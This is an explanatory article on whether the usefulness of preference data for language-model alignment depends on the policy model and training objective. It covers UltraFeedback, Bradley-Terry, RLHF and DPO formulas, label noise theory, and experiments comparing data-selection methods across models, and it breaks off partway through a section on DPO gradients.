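# Whether the usefulness of preference data depends on the policy model and training objective

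## What is preference data, and what does it mean to call it useful?

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. The labels come from people or from another language model. Developers train language models on tens of thousands of these records, usually late in development, to make the models' answers more helpful, more accurate or less harmful.

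Large preference datasets contain mistakes, repetitions and comparisons from which a model learns little, so people who train models often keep only part of the data. Researchers disagree about how to choose that part. If a comparison is equally useful for any model and training method, someone can score it once and publish the score for everyone to use. But a selection that works well for one model may work badly for another if usefulness depends on the model being trained and the training method.

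### How a preference pair comes about

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response (the better one) and a rejected response (the worse one). To build UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used open preference datasets, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public collections. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models such as Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and had each write a response. They included large and small models from the same family in the pool so that a recognisable writing style would not give away the quality of an answer.

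GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given a written description of what each score meant, received all four responses to a prompt at once, and had to give a reason for each score. This produced 255,864 scored responses.

Most preference training uses UltraFeedback-Binarized, a version of UltraFeedback that converts its scores into pairs. According to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the response with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is drawn at random from the other three. The gap in quality within a pair therefore depends partly on luck, since an excellent answer may be paired with a nearly equal one or a terrible one. The procedure doesn't take into account which model will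 later train on the pair.

In a test by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4's preference labels were about as trustworthy as another person's, but people often disagreed on the comparisons. Three students judged 400 comparisons as win, tie or loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. Random answers would agree with a student 33% of the time.

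### From pairs to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy is the model being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. Before preference training, the model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to reproduce example responses. A frozen copy of the SFT model typically serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which the policy should stay close to.

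To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that connects them to a numerical score. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

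The judge picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Only score differences within a prompt matter, so adding 10 to the score of every response to the same prompt changes no prediction. The model is a deliberate simplification. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends it because it yields a simple loss, but warns against reading it as a full account of why preferences vary.

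Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, by making the observed labels as probable as possible. They then train the policy to write responses that score well, subject to a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

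Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and the policy's own responses, $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the RLHF objective, which is that its best possible policy has an exact formula:

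$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the formula around and express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

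The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

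In this formula, $D$ is the preference dataset, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over pairs in the dataset, and $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ keep their earlier meanings. The implicit reward margin, $m_\theta$, is $\beta$ times how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

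Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the margin of every pair is initially zero and its loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of a chosen response by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6, the margin becomes $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the loss falls to about 0.31. Another model may reach a different margin on the same pair, so one model can have more left to learn from it than the other.

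### A correct label is not the same as a useful pair

A label is correct if the response marked as better is better by the standard being applied. Many labels are wrong, or at least doubtful. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran an independent reward model over five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, its scores matched the label in only 70–80% of cases. Argilla, a maker of annotation software, reviewed UltraFeedback's top-rated responses and noticed a strong mismatch between their overall scores and their actual quality.

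Sometimes the standard itself is in dispute. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that the binarized labels reduce four separate scores to one preference. When helpfulness and safety conflict, the label has to favour one, and a reasonable person could have favoured the other.

A preference pair can be correctly labeled and still be bad to train on. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) study pairs in which the chosen response is better than the rejected one but both are bad. DPO aims to raise the probability of the chosen response, so a model that already writes better answers may get worse by learning to imitate it. A correct pair can also be useless because it duplicates one already in the dataset.

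The standard way to make usefulness precise is the leave-one-out effect. Train a model with the pair, train it again without the pair, and compare:

$$U(d) = V\big(A(D)\big) - V\big(A(D \setminus \{d\})\big).$$

$D$ is the training set, including the pair $d$, and $D \setminus \{d\}$ is the same set with $d$ removed. $A$ is the whole training procedure: the starting model, the objective, the value of $\beta$, the learning rate, and the number of passes over the data. $V$ is the evaluation, with higher values being better. A positive $U(d)$ means the pair helped. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) similarly evaluates a choice of which pairs to label by how well the final trained policy performs.

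*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), written before preference training of chatbots was common, argues that the value of a piece of data in machine learning depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the dataset. The choice of evaluation alone can determine whether preference data appears useful or harmful. When Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model on a dataset of code comparisons, its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 57.9 to 70.7, while its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1.

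The definition has practical weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues train on 48,908 pairs from UltraFeedback-Binarized, so computing exact values for all of them would take 48,909 training runs. Influence functions avoid this by estimating the effect of each example from gradients. Removing one pair from tens of thousands also changes the model very little, probably less than changing the random seed would. *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that leave-one-out also undervalues an example that has an exact duplicate, because removing either copy leaves the other in place. Ghorbani and Zou prefer the Data Shapley value, which averages a data point's contribution over all possible subsets of the rest. They found that mislabelled points end up near the bottom of that ranking, so correctness and usefulness are related. Most experiments in preference research get around the difficulty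 of valuing single pairs by adding or removing many pairs at once.

### The two views, and who actually holds them

On the fixed-quality view, the value of a pair is a property of the data and is the same for every model and objective. This view has a lot in its favor, since a reversed label points any model in the wrong direction and a garbled response is a defect whichever model trains on it. The view is also convenient because, as Rafailov and colleagues remark, practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets than generate and label new responses for each model.

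According to the dependence view, the value of a pair varies with the policy model, the training configuration and the objective. This is trivially true under the definition above, since the formula includes the training procedure. The interesting claim is the empirical one that the variation is large enough to change which pairs one should keep.

Zhang and colleagues argue most explicitly for dependence. They say the common practice of filtering pairs by external scores, from GPT-4 or a separate reward model, "implicitly assumes" that quality is intrinsic to the data. They call quality inherently a property of the model in the abstract, but say more cautiously in the introduction that it is *also* a property of the model.

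People who filter by external scores mostly do not need the assumption that Zhang and colleagues attribute to them. Someone preparing data for a single model needs the scores to work only for that model, while someone preparing data for many models only needs the kept pairs to be more useful on average than the dropped ones. Both needs can be met even if usefulness depends a good deal on the model.

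Some of the methods on Zhang and colleagues' list are not model-blind. Morimura and colleagues use an external reward model to compare the chosen response with one the policy has just written for the same prompt, and they discard the pair if the policy's response scores higher. The filter therefore removes pairs for a strong policy that it would keep for a weak one. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, justify filtering on the grounds that preference labels are noisy, which does not assume that quality is universal. They combine external scores with the implicit reward margins of a small model after a short round of DPO. According to *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), an active-learning method by Muldrew and colleagues builds its pairs from the policy's own responses and favours prompts on which the policy is uncertain.

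Other work openly combines the two kinds of signal. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) scores a pair by the gap between the margin an external reward model assigns to it and the margin the current policy has reached. This selects pairs in which one response is clearly better but the policy cannot yet tell the two apart. Zhang and colleagues concede that this method partly takes the model's perspective.

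The charge of treating quality as fixed applies better to people who publish one filtered dataset for everyone to use. They assume that the ranking of pairs from best to worst is roughly the same across the models their users will train. This is a weaker assumption than strictly fixed quality, but it could still be wrong.

### Three strengths of dependence

"It depends on the model" can mean at least three things, and they have very different consequences.

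The weakest version of the claim that usefulness depends on the model is that the same preference pair can raise one model's win rate a lot and another's only a little. Hardly anyone would deny this, and it makes little difference to data selection, because both models should still train on the same pairs.

A stronger version of the claim is that the ranking of pairs varies between models. Pair $d$ is more useful than pair $e$ for model A but less useful for model B, though both pairs may help both models. If the budget allows only 10,000 pairs, the best 10,000 will differ between the models, so no single published selection will be best for both.

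In the strongest version, the same preference pair helps one model and harms another. Even a developer with an unlimited budget then has to select data separately for each model, because the full dataset contains pairs that improve one model and make the other worse. Evidence for the weakest version is often presented as if it supported the strongest, so it helps to check which of the three versions a result supports.

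### How to test it

A crossed design can distinguish between the views by training each of several models on each of several datasets while keeping everything else the same. The numbers below are invented and show how many points of win rate each of two models gains over its own SFT starting point.

| Invented pattern | Model A, data 1 | Model A, data 2 | Model B, data 1 | Model B, data 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
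| Dataset effect only | +6 | +2 | +6 | +2 |
| Model effect only | +6 | +6 | +9 | +9 |
| Both effects, no interaction | +6 | +2 | +9 | +5 |
| Interaction: size of the advantage | +6 | +2 | +12 | +3 |
| Interaction: ranking | +6 | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Interaction: sign | +6 | +2 | −3 | +5 |

A dataset effect means that data 1 beats data 2 for both models. A model effect means that model B gains more than model A from both datasets. An interaction means that the advantage of data 1 over data 2 depends on the model. In the third row, that advantage is 4 points for both models, so there is no interaction, although B gains more from each dataset. In the fourth row, it is 4 points for A and 9 for B, which is an interaction, but data 1 is still the better choice for both. Only the last two rows contradict a sensible version of the fixed-quality view.

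Reversals also matter because stretching or squeezing the scale cannot swap first and second place. An interaction that changes only the size of an effect can be an artefact of the scale, for instance because a model that already wins 95% of its comparisons has little room to improve.

A study that trains one model on many datasets can detect differences between the datasets, but it can't show whether those differences depend on the model. Training many models on one dataset can't show this either, because it only compares the models. Testing for an interaction requires training several models on each of several datasets. To test whether usefulness depends on the objective, one can use the same design but vary the training method instead of the model, for example by comparing DPO with an alternative.

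Djuhera and colleagues ran a real version of this test. They took a Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen-2.5-7B model, both after SFT on the same data, trained each on five preference datasets with identical settings, and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks. Subtracting the SFT scores gives these gains:

| Dataset | Gain, Llama | Gain, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +3.87 | +3.01 |
| ORPO | +2.00 | +1.97 |
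| UltraFeedback | +1.30 | +1.84 |
| HelpSteer | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.07 | +1.56 |

The top three keep their order, as the fixed-quality view would predict, but the code dataset does not fit that view. It is practically useless for Llama on average but clearly better than HelpSteer for Qwen. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, it lowers Llama's score by 2.6 points and raises Qwen's by 3.0. However, with 14 benchmarks and five datasets, a few such reversals will occur by chance, and this one would need repeated runs to confirm it. The datasets also differ in size, so the comparison is between whole collections rather than equal numbers of pairs.

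A smaller experiment in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compares two sets of 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Both responses are good in one set and bad in the other, and the two responses in every pair have tied scores. After DPO, Mistral-7B does better with the good pairs (a length-controlled win rate of 4.20% against 3.27%), while LLaMA-3-8B does better with the bad pairs (2.88% against 2.68%). The ranking of the two sets reverses between the models, but the LLaMA gap corresponds to about two of the 805 prompts in the benchmark, AlpacaEval.

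Sometimes, when several models are trained on the same set of datasets, the datasets rank the same way for every model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that building all preference pairs from only two generator models gives consistently worse results, whatever the family or size of the model being trained. This is an effect of the dataset, so anyone can act on it without knowing which model will be trained.

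Crossed tests on whole datasets can miss the strongest form of dependence on the model, in which the same preference pair helps one model and harms another. Gains and losses from individual pairs can cancel in the total, so a dataset can help two models equally even when its pairs have opposite effects on them.

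## How far can data quality be judged without knowing the model?

Suppose a prompt asks for the boiling point of water at an altitude of 3,000 metres, and the two responses are "about 90 °C" and "100 °C". The first is correct. If the dataset marks the second as better, DPO pushes a model towards the wrong answer, whatever its size or previous training.

The strongest case for fixed quality builds on examples like this. Developers want much the same things from their models, train them with a handful of similar losses and test them on the same benchmarks. Open models of similar size have probably also been trained on much of the same text, so they share many weaknesses. A preference pair that helps one of them should then usually help the others too, and scores computed without the policy model should identify data that improves many models.

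### Signals that ignore the policy model

The most basic signal of quality is whether the label is correct, and sometimes this is known from how the data was made. Code-Preference-Pairs matches working programs with copies that had bugs inserted, so the better version is known. In the audit by Djuhera and colleagues, a reward model's scores contradicted fewer labels in this dataset than in the four others.

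Most prompts have no answer key, so dataset builders rely on opinions. They can ask several people or models to judge each pair and keep only the pairs on which the judges agree. Disagreement may mean a wrong label, a close call or a difference in taste. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label, because judges can share a bias, such as favoring long answers. Requiring agreement can also mean discarding many pairs. The students who checked UltraFeedback, for example, often disagreed.

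A language model acting as judge can score each response, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, but a short scale produces many ties. A reward model gives finer scores and takes little compute to run. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a reward model and a language-model judge ranked the responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts differently. Training on the reward model's choices produced a better model than training on the judge's, but the paper gives no figures for the difference.

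Two reward-model scores, $r_w$ for the chosen response and $r_l$ for the rejected one, give three signals. The label looks correct if $r_w > r_l$. The score gap, $r_w - r_l$, measures how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. The chosen score, $r_w$, measures the quality of the chosen response itself. A pair scored 9 and 8 has a better chosen response than a pair scored 4 and 1 but a smaller gap, so filtering by chosen score would favor the first pair, while filtering by gap would favor the second.

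Chosen scores are less comparable across prompts than score gaps are. The Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences within a prompt, so a 5 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 5 on another. Djuhera and colleagues found that chosen and rejected responses both tend to score higher when the prompt is harder or better written. A filter that keeps the highest chosen scores across a dataset therefore selects partly for harder or better-written prompts.

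### When do wrong labels hurt?

A wrong label is the clearest candidate for a defect that harms every model, but a few of them may do little damage if the correct labels outvote them. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, work out when this happens. Their analysis covers any objective of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[f(m_\theta)\big],$$

where $m_\theta$ is the implicit reward margin. DPO uses $f(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. SLiC uses $f(m) = \max(0,\, 1-m)$, a hinge loss that ignores a pair once its margin reaches 1. IPO, another alternative to DPO, uses $f(m) = (m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$.

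In the main version of the theory, each label is flipped independently with probability $\epsilon$. A second version, in which flips are more likely on close calls, gives nearly the same results. The error measure is the share of new pairs on which the trained model fails to favour the better response (a margin of zero or less).

To make the problem tractable, Im and Li assume that every response is a single token and that prompts come in two kinds, with opposite correct answers. The model represents each prompt as a vector of $d$ numbers. Vectors for one kind of prompt cluster around one direction and vectors for the other kind around another. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. If the two directions are far enough apart, then early in training and with high probability,

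$$\text{error} \le c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{as long as}\quad \epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs and $c$ and $C$ are constants. The bound on the error does not contain $\epsilon$. With tight clusters and enough data, the model can therefore remain almost perfect with a large minority of its labels reversed. The tolerable share of wrong labels moves towards one half as $N$ grows. At exactly one half the labels carry no information and the model is right half the time.

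Training needs more pairs when labels are noisy. If 25 of 100 labels are reversed, 75 push the model the right way and 25 push it back, for a net push of 50 instead of 100. In general, the signal is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of labels reversed. Random variation averages out only with the square root of the number of pairs, so the number needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. That is about 4 times as many pairs at 25% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

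These numbers help in interpreting complaints about public data. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of human preferences, are wrong. An audit by Djuhera and colleagues called into question 20–30% of the labels in four other datasets. If all of those labels were wrong and the errors were random, the datasets would need roughly three to six times as many pairs as clean ones. That is inefficient, but someone with tens of thousands of pairs could tolerate it.

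However, real errors are often not random. A judge that prefers long answers repeats the same mistake, and collecting more of its labels reinforces the mistake instead of averaging it out. The theory also concerns whether a model can tell good responses from bad ones, which is not quite the same as whether it writes good ones.

Im and Li tested the predictions on two sets of statements from Anthropic's model evaluations, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about a willingness to make acausal trades. They reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels, trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and averaged the results over ten runs. The model stayed accurate up to a higher noise level on the acausal-trade statements, which it separates more clearly.

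They then repeated the test on two more models. The distance between the average vectors of the two kinds of statement differed a great deal:

| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

On both topics, wrong labels harmed the instruction-tuned model least and the 3B model most, so even the harm from a wrong label depends on the model. This is the weakest kind of dependence, though, because clean labels should still be better for all three models. A developer can safely correct or drop mislabelled pairs without knowing which model will be trained on them, but can't predict how much this will help.

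### Is a good answer worth more than a wide gap?

Even when the labels are correct, a dataset builder has to decide which pairs to keep. Common advice was to look for a wide gap between the two responses. Pan and colleagues tested this advice by changing the chosen and rejected responses separately.

The dataset combined 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback with 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. The responses came from two versions of UltraFeedback and from Mistral models, and a single reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored them all. Each prompt had five responses, ranked as best, high, medium, low and worst. This ranking compares only answers to the same prompt, so it avoids the problem of comparing scores across prompts.

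Pan and colleagues then built datasets from different combinations of tiers and ran DPO on each, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and two passes over the data. Every result is the average of three runs with different random seeds. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares the model's answers with a baseline's. Before DPO, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. On the UltraFeedback prompts the results were:

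| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Mean chosen score | Mean rejected score | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 |

Raising the chosen response from low to best adds 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst adds only 2.9, even though the second change moves the reward-model score further. Per point of reward-model score, improving the chosen response adds about five times as much as worsening the rejected one.

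The quality of the rejected response does seem to matter a little. On AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate rises at every step as the rejected response gets worse, although Pan and colleagues correctly stress that there is no steady trend across their benchmarks as a whole. They also overstate how consistently performance improves with the quality of the chosen response. They describe every benchmark as rising, but on UltraFeedback the scores on IFEval and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, both dip when the chosen response goes from low to medium quality.

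Raising the chosen tier also widens the gap, so the table alone doesn't fully separate the two. A further experiment with six UltraFeedback datasets does. In two pairs of these datasets the chosen responses are identical and only the rejected ones differ. The rows below run from the best chosen responses to the worst:

| Mean chosen score | Mean gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
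| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Ranking the datasets by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by chosen score, and the gap only determines the order among datasets with identical chosen responses. When the gap is nearly constant, better chosen responses raise the win rate by 8.7 points in one comparison (24.3 to 33.0) and 7.1 in another (21.3 to 28.4). When the chosen responses are fixed, a wider gap raises it by 1.4 or 0.8 points. The paper also attributes larger gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points to the gap, but the chosen responses also improve in those comparisons.

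Wide gaps between chosen and rejected responses are probably considered useful because they often come with excellent chosen responses. Generating more candidates for each prompt and keeping the best and the worst both widens the gap and improves the chosen response. Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the asymmetry, based on the policy that minimises the DPO loss, and report that fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone does nearly as well as one variant of DPO.

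The Open Assistant 2 results show that a reward score does not fully measure the value of preference data. The dataset's best tier has a mean score of −3.00, close to the −3.22 of UltraFeedback's high tier. When paired with the worst responses, Open Assistant 2's best tier gives a win rate of 20.9%, compared with 30.9% for UltraFeedback's high tier. UltraFeedback has nine times as many prompts, which may explain much of the difference, and the prompts are also different. With Open Assistant 2 data, the model's IFEval score fell below its starting value of 74.3 whichever tiers were used. It dropped to 72.3 with the best chosen responses and to 66.5 with the low ones, although the chosen tier scored higher than the rejected tier on the reward model in both cases.

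All of these runs start from one model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, so they can't show whether the ranking of the datasets would be the same for another model. The best responses in the pool were probably much better than this model's own, which left it plenty to learn from them. For a model that already writes better answers, the advantage of choosing the best responses could shrink or disappear.

### Does one selection suit eight models?

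*When Data Is the Algorithm* provides a better test, because Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on each dataset. They checked labels with a reward model called FsfairX and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate each prompt's clarity and difficulty and sort it by task. None of these ratings used the models being trained on the data.

They then used the ratings to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five they had audited. The first version keeps a pair only if

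- the prompt is rated good or excellent and is more than very easy,
- FsfairX scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and
- the chosen response's score is above the 25th percentile for its dataset (the 80th for code).

This left about 170,000 pairs after duplicates were removed, compared with 273,000 in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. The first version did poorly on some tests of programming and instruction-following, so Djuhera and colleagues put back 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code. They then put back 3,000 pairs on reasoning and information-seeking that had average prompts but high-scoring responses. The table gives each version's average score over 14 benchmarks, relative to the same model trained on TuluDPO.

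| Model | First version (170,000) | Final version (190,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.20 | +2.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.92 | +2.49 |
| Apertus-8B | +0.29 | +1.94 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +0.87 | +1.75 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | −0.32 | +1.17 |
| Instella-3B | +0.36 | +1.29 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | −0.53 | +1.26 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.15 | +1.11 |

The final version beats TuluDPO on all eight models with 30% fewer pairs. This is the best evidence so far for the fixed-quality view, because the pairs were selected without looking inside any of these models. The benefit varies by a factor of about two and is larger for the 7B and 8B models.

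Judging pairs one at a time accounts for little of that success. The first version, which relies mainly on such judgements, gains 0.24 points on average and does slightly worse than TuluDPO on both SmolLM models. Adding back 20,000 pairs to improve the mix of tasks raises the average gain to 1.64 points. Part of a pair's value therefore seems to depend on what the rest of the dataset lacks, and scoring pairs individually can't measure that.

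The result is also somewhat weaker evidence because Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the recipe after seeing where Llama and Qwen scored badly. The final scores of those two models therefore partly reflect tuning to the benchmarks. The other six models are a fairer check on whether the selection transfers between models, although they were scored on the same benchmarks.

The rankings of the original datasets show a similar pattern. TuluDPO comes first for all eight models, but it is also by far the largest dataset. Lower down, the order depends on the model. HelpSteer beats Code-Preference-Pairs for five models and loses to it for Qwen and both OLMo models. For six of the models, the paper swaps the ORPO and UltraFeedback scores between tables, so we can't tell from it which of those two datasets is better for those models.

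A smaller experiment in the same paper supports checking labels over selecting for wide gaps. Djuhera and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, in two ways and trained Llama and Qwen on each version. Dropping the pairs whose labels disagreed with FsfairX raised the average score by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest gaps lowered it by 1.08 and 0.67. The gap filter may have done worse partly because it discarded so much data, but the label filter did better for both models.

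### Do different evaluators pick the same data?

If quality is a property of the data, independent evaluators should roughly agree on which examples are good. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a selection method based on agreement, then tested the effect of changing the evaluators.

Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model to be trained, wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored each response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could deduct up to 0.15 points from each score. A response counted as good if all three scores were at least 7 and as bad if all three were at most 4. The method discarded all other responses, along with any whose scores had a variance of 2.5 or more.

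Yao and colleagues kept only 1,871 of the 54,236 responses and trained a model on them with KTO, an objective that uses single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. The model scored 7.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, against 7.10 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen responses. Selecting by helpfulness alone gave 7.18.

The sensitivity test involved rewriting the scoring instructions or replacing the evaluator, selecting again from the same pool of responses, and retraining Mistral. The last column gives wins minus losses against a model trained with SimPO, another preference method, as judged by GPT-4o on 129 prompts.

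| Evaluator | Shared with original selection | MT-Bench | IFEval (%) | Net wins over SimPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original instructions | 100% | 7.50 | 57.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reworded instructions | 84.7% | 7.47 | 56.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, stricter on facts | 82.1% | 7.48 | 57.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.4% | 7.45 | 56.6 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% | 7.46 | 56.7 | 19.4 |

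Selections made by evaluators from different companies shared over 70% of their responses with the original selection, while a random selection of the same size would share less than 4%. The evaluators are evidently responding to many of the same features, though these could include shared biases as well as real quality.

The benchmark scores changed little across selections, but the original selection had raised Mistral's MT-Bench score by only 0.09, from 7.41 before any training. Switching to the Llama evaluator removed more than half of that gain. The IFEval results are more reassuring, since every alternative selection kept at least 85% of the improvement over the starting score of 52.7. The fall in net wins from 23.3 to 18.5 points is equivalent to about six prompts.

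One result from the same study fits poorly with this stability. Removing the flaw-finder enlarged the selection only from 1,871 to 2,043, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.50 to 7.24. Replacing the evaluator changed more of the selection and lowered the score by at most 0.05. Either the flaw-finder catches a few unusually harmful responses, or MT-Bench scores vary by more than the reported spread of about 0.05 between random seeds.

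The sensitivity test used only Mistral. Yao and colleagues also ran the original method on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method kept a similar share of responses, 3.41%, but the trained model scored 7.80 on MT-Bench, slightly below its score of 7.85 before training. Llama trained on its own responses, so this result doesn't show how it would have done with the responses selected for Mistral. Yao and colleagues say their experiments do not establish whether a selection made for one model can be reused for another.

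## Why can the same pair teach two models different things?

DPO trains a model in small steps, each adjusting the parameters to lower the loss. The step that a preference pair produces depends on the model as well as the pair's text. In theory, much of this dependence disappears if training runs to completion on unlimited data, but actual training uses limited data and stops early.

### The gradient of a single pair

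The loss of one pair is $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, and its slope with respect to the margin is $-(1-\sigma(m_\theta))$. The margin is $\beta$ times a difference of log-probabilities, minus a reference term that stays constant during training. The chain rule then gives the direction in which DPO moves the parameters:

$$-\nabla_\theta\big[-\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big] = \beta\,\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(m_\theta)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(g_w-g_l\big)}_{\text{direction}}$$

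Here $g_w$ is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the change in parameters that raises the log-probability of the chosen response fastest, and $g_l$ is the corresponding gradient for the rejected response. The weight is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's effect on the parameters, while the direction has one entry per parameter and determines which way they move. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without the weight can cause the model to degenerate.

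The weight depends on the margin, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio difference. This difference is zero if the policy still matches the reference model, positive if the policy has moved towards the chosen response, and negative if it has moved towards the rejected one.

| Log-ratio difference | Margin, $\beta=0.1$ | Weight, $\beta=0.1$ | Margin, $\beta=0.01$ | Weight, $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
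| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| −20 | −2 | 0.88 | −0.2 | 0.55 |

Small changes per token can add up to a difference of 40 over a long response. With two 200-token responses, a model reaches it by raising the average log-probability per token by 0.1 on the chosen response and lowering it by 0.1 on the rejected one.

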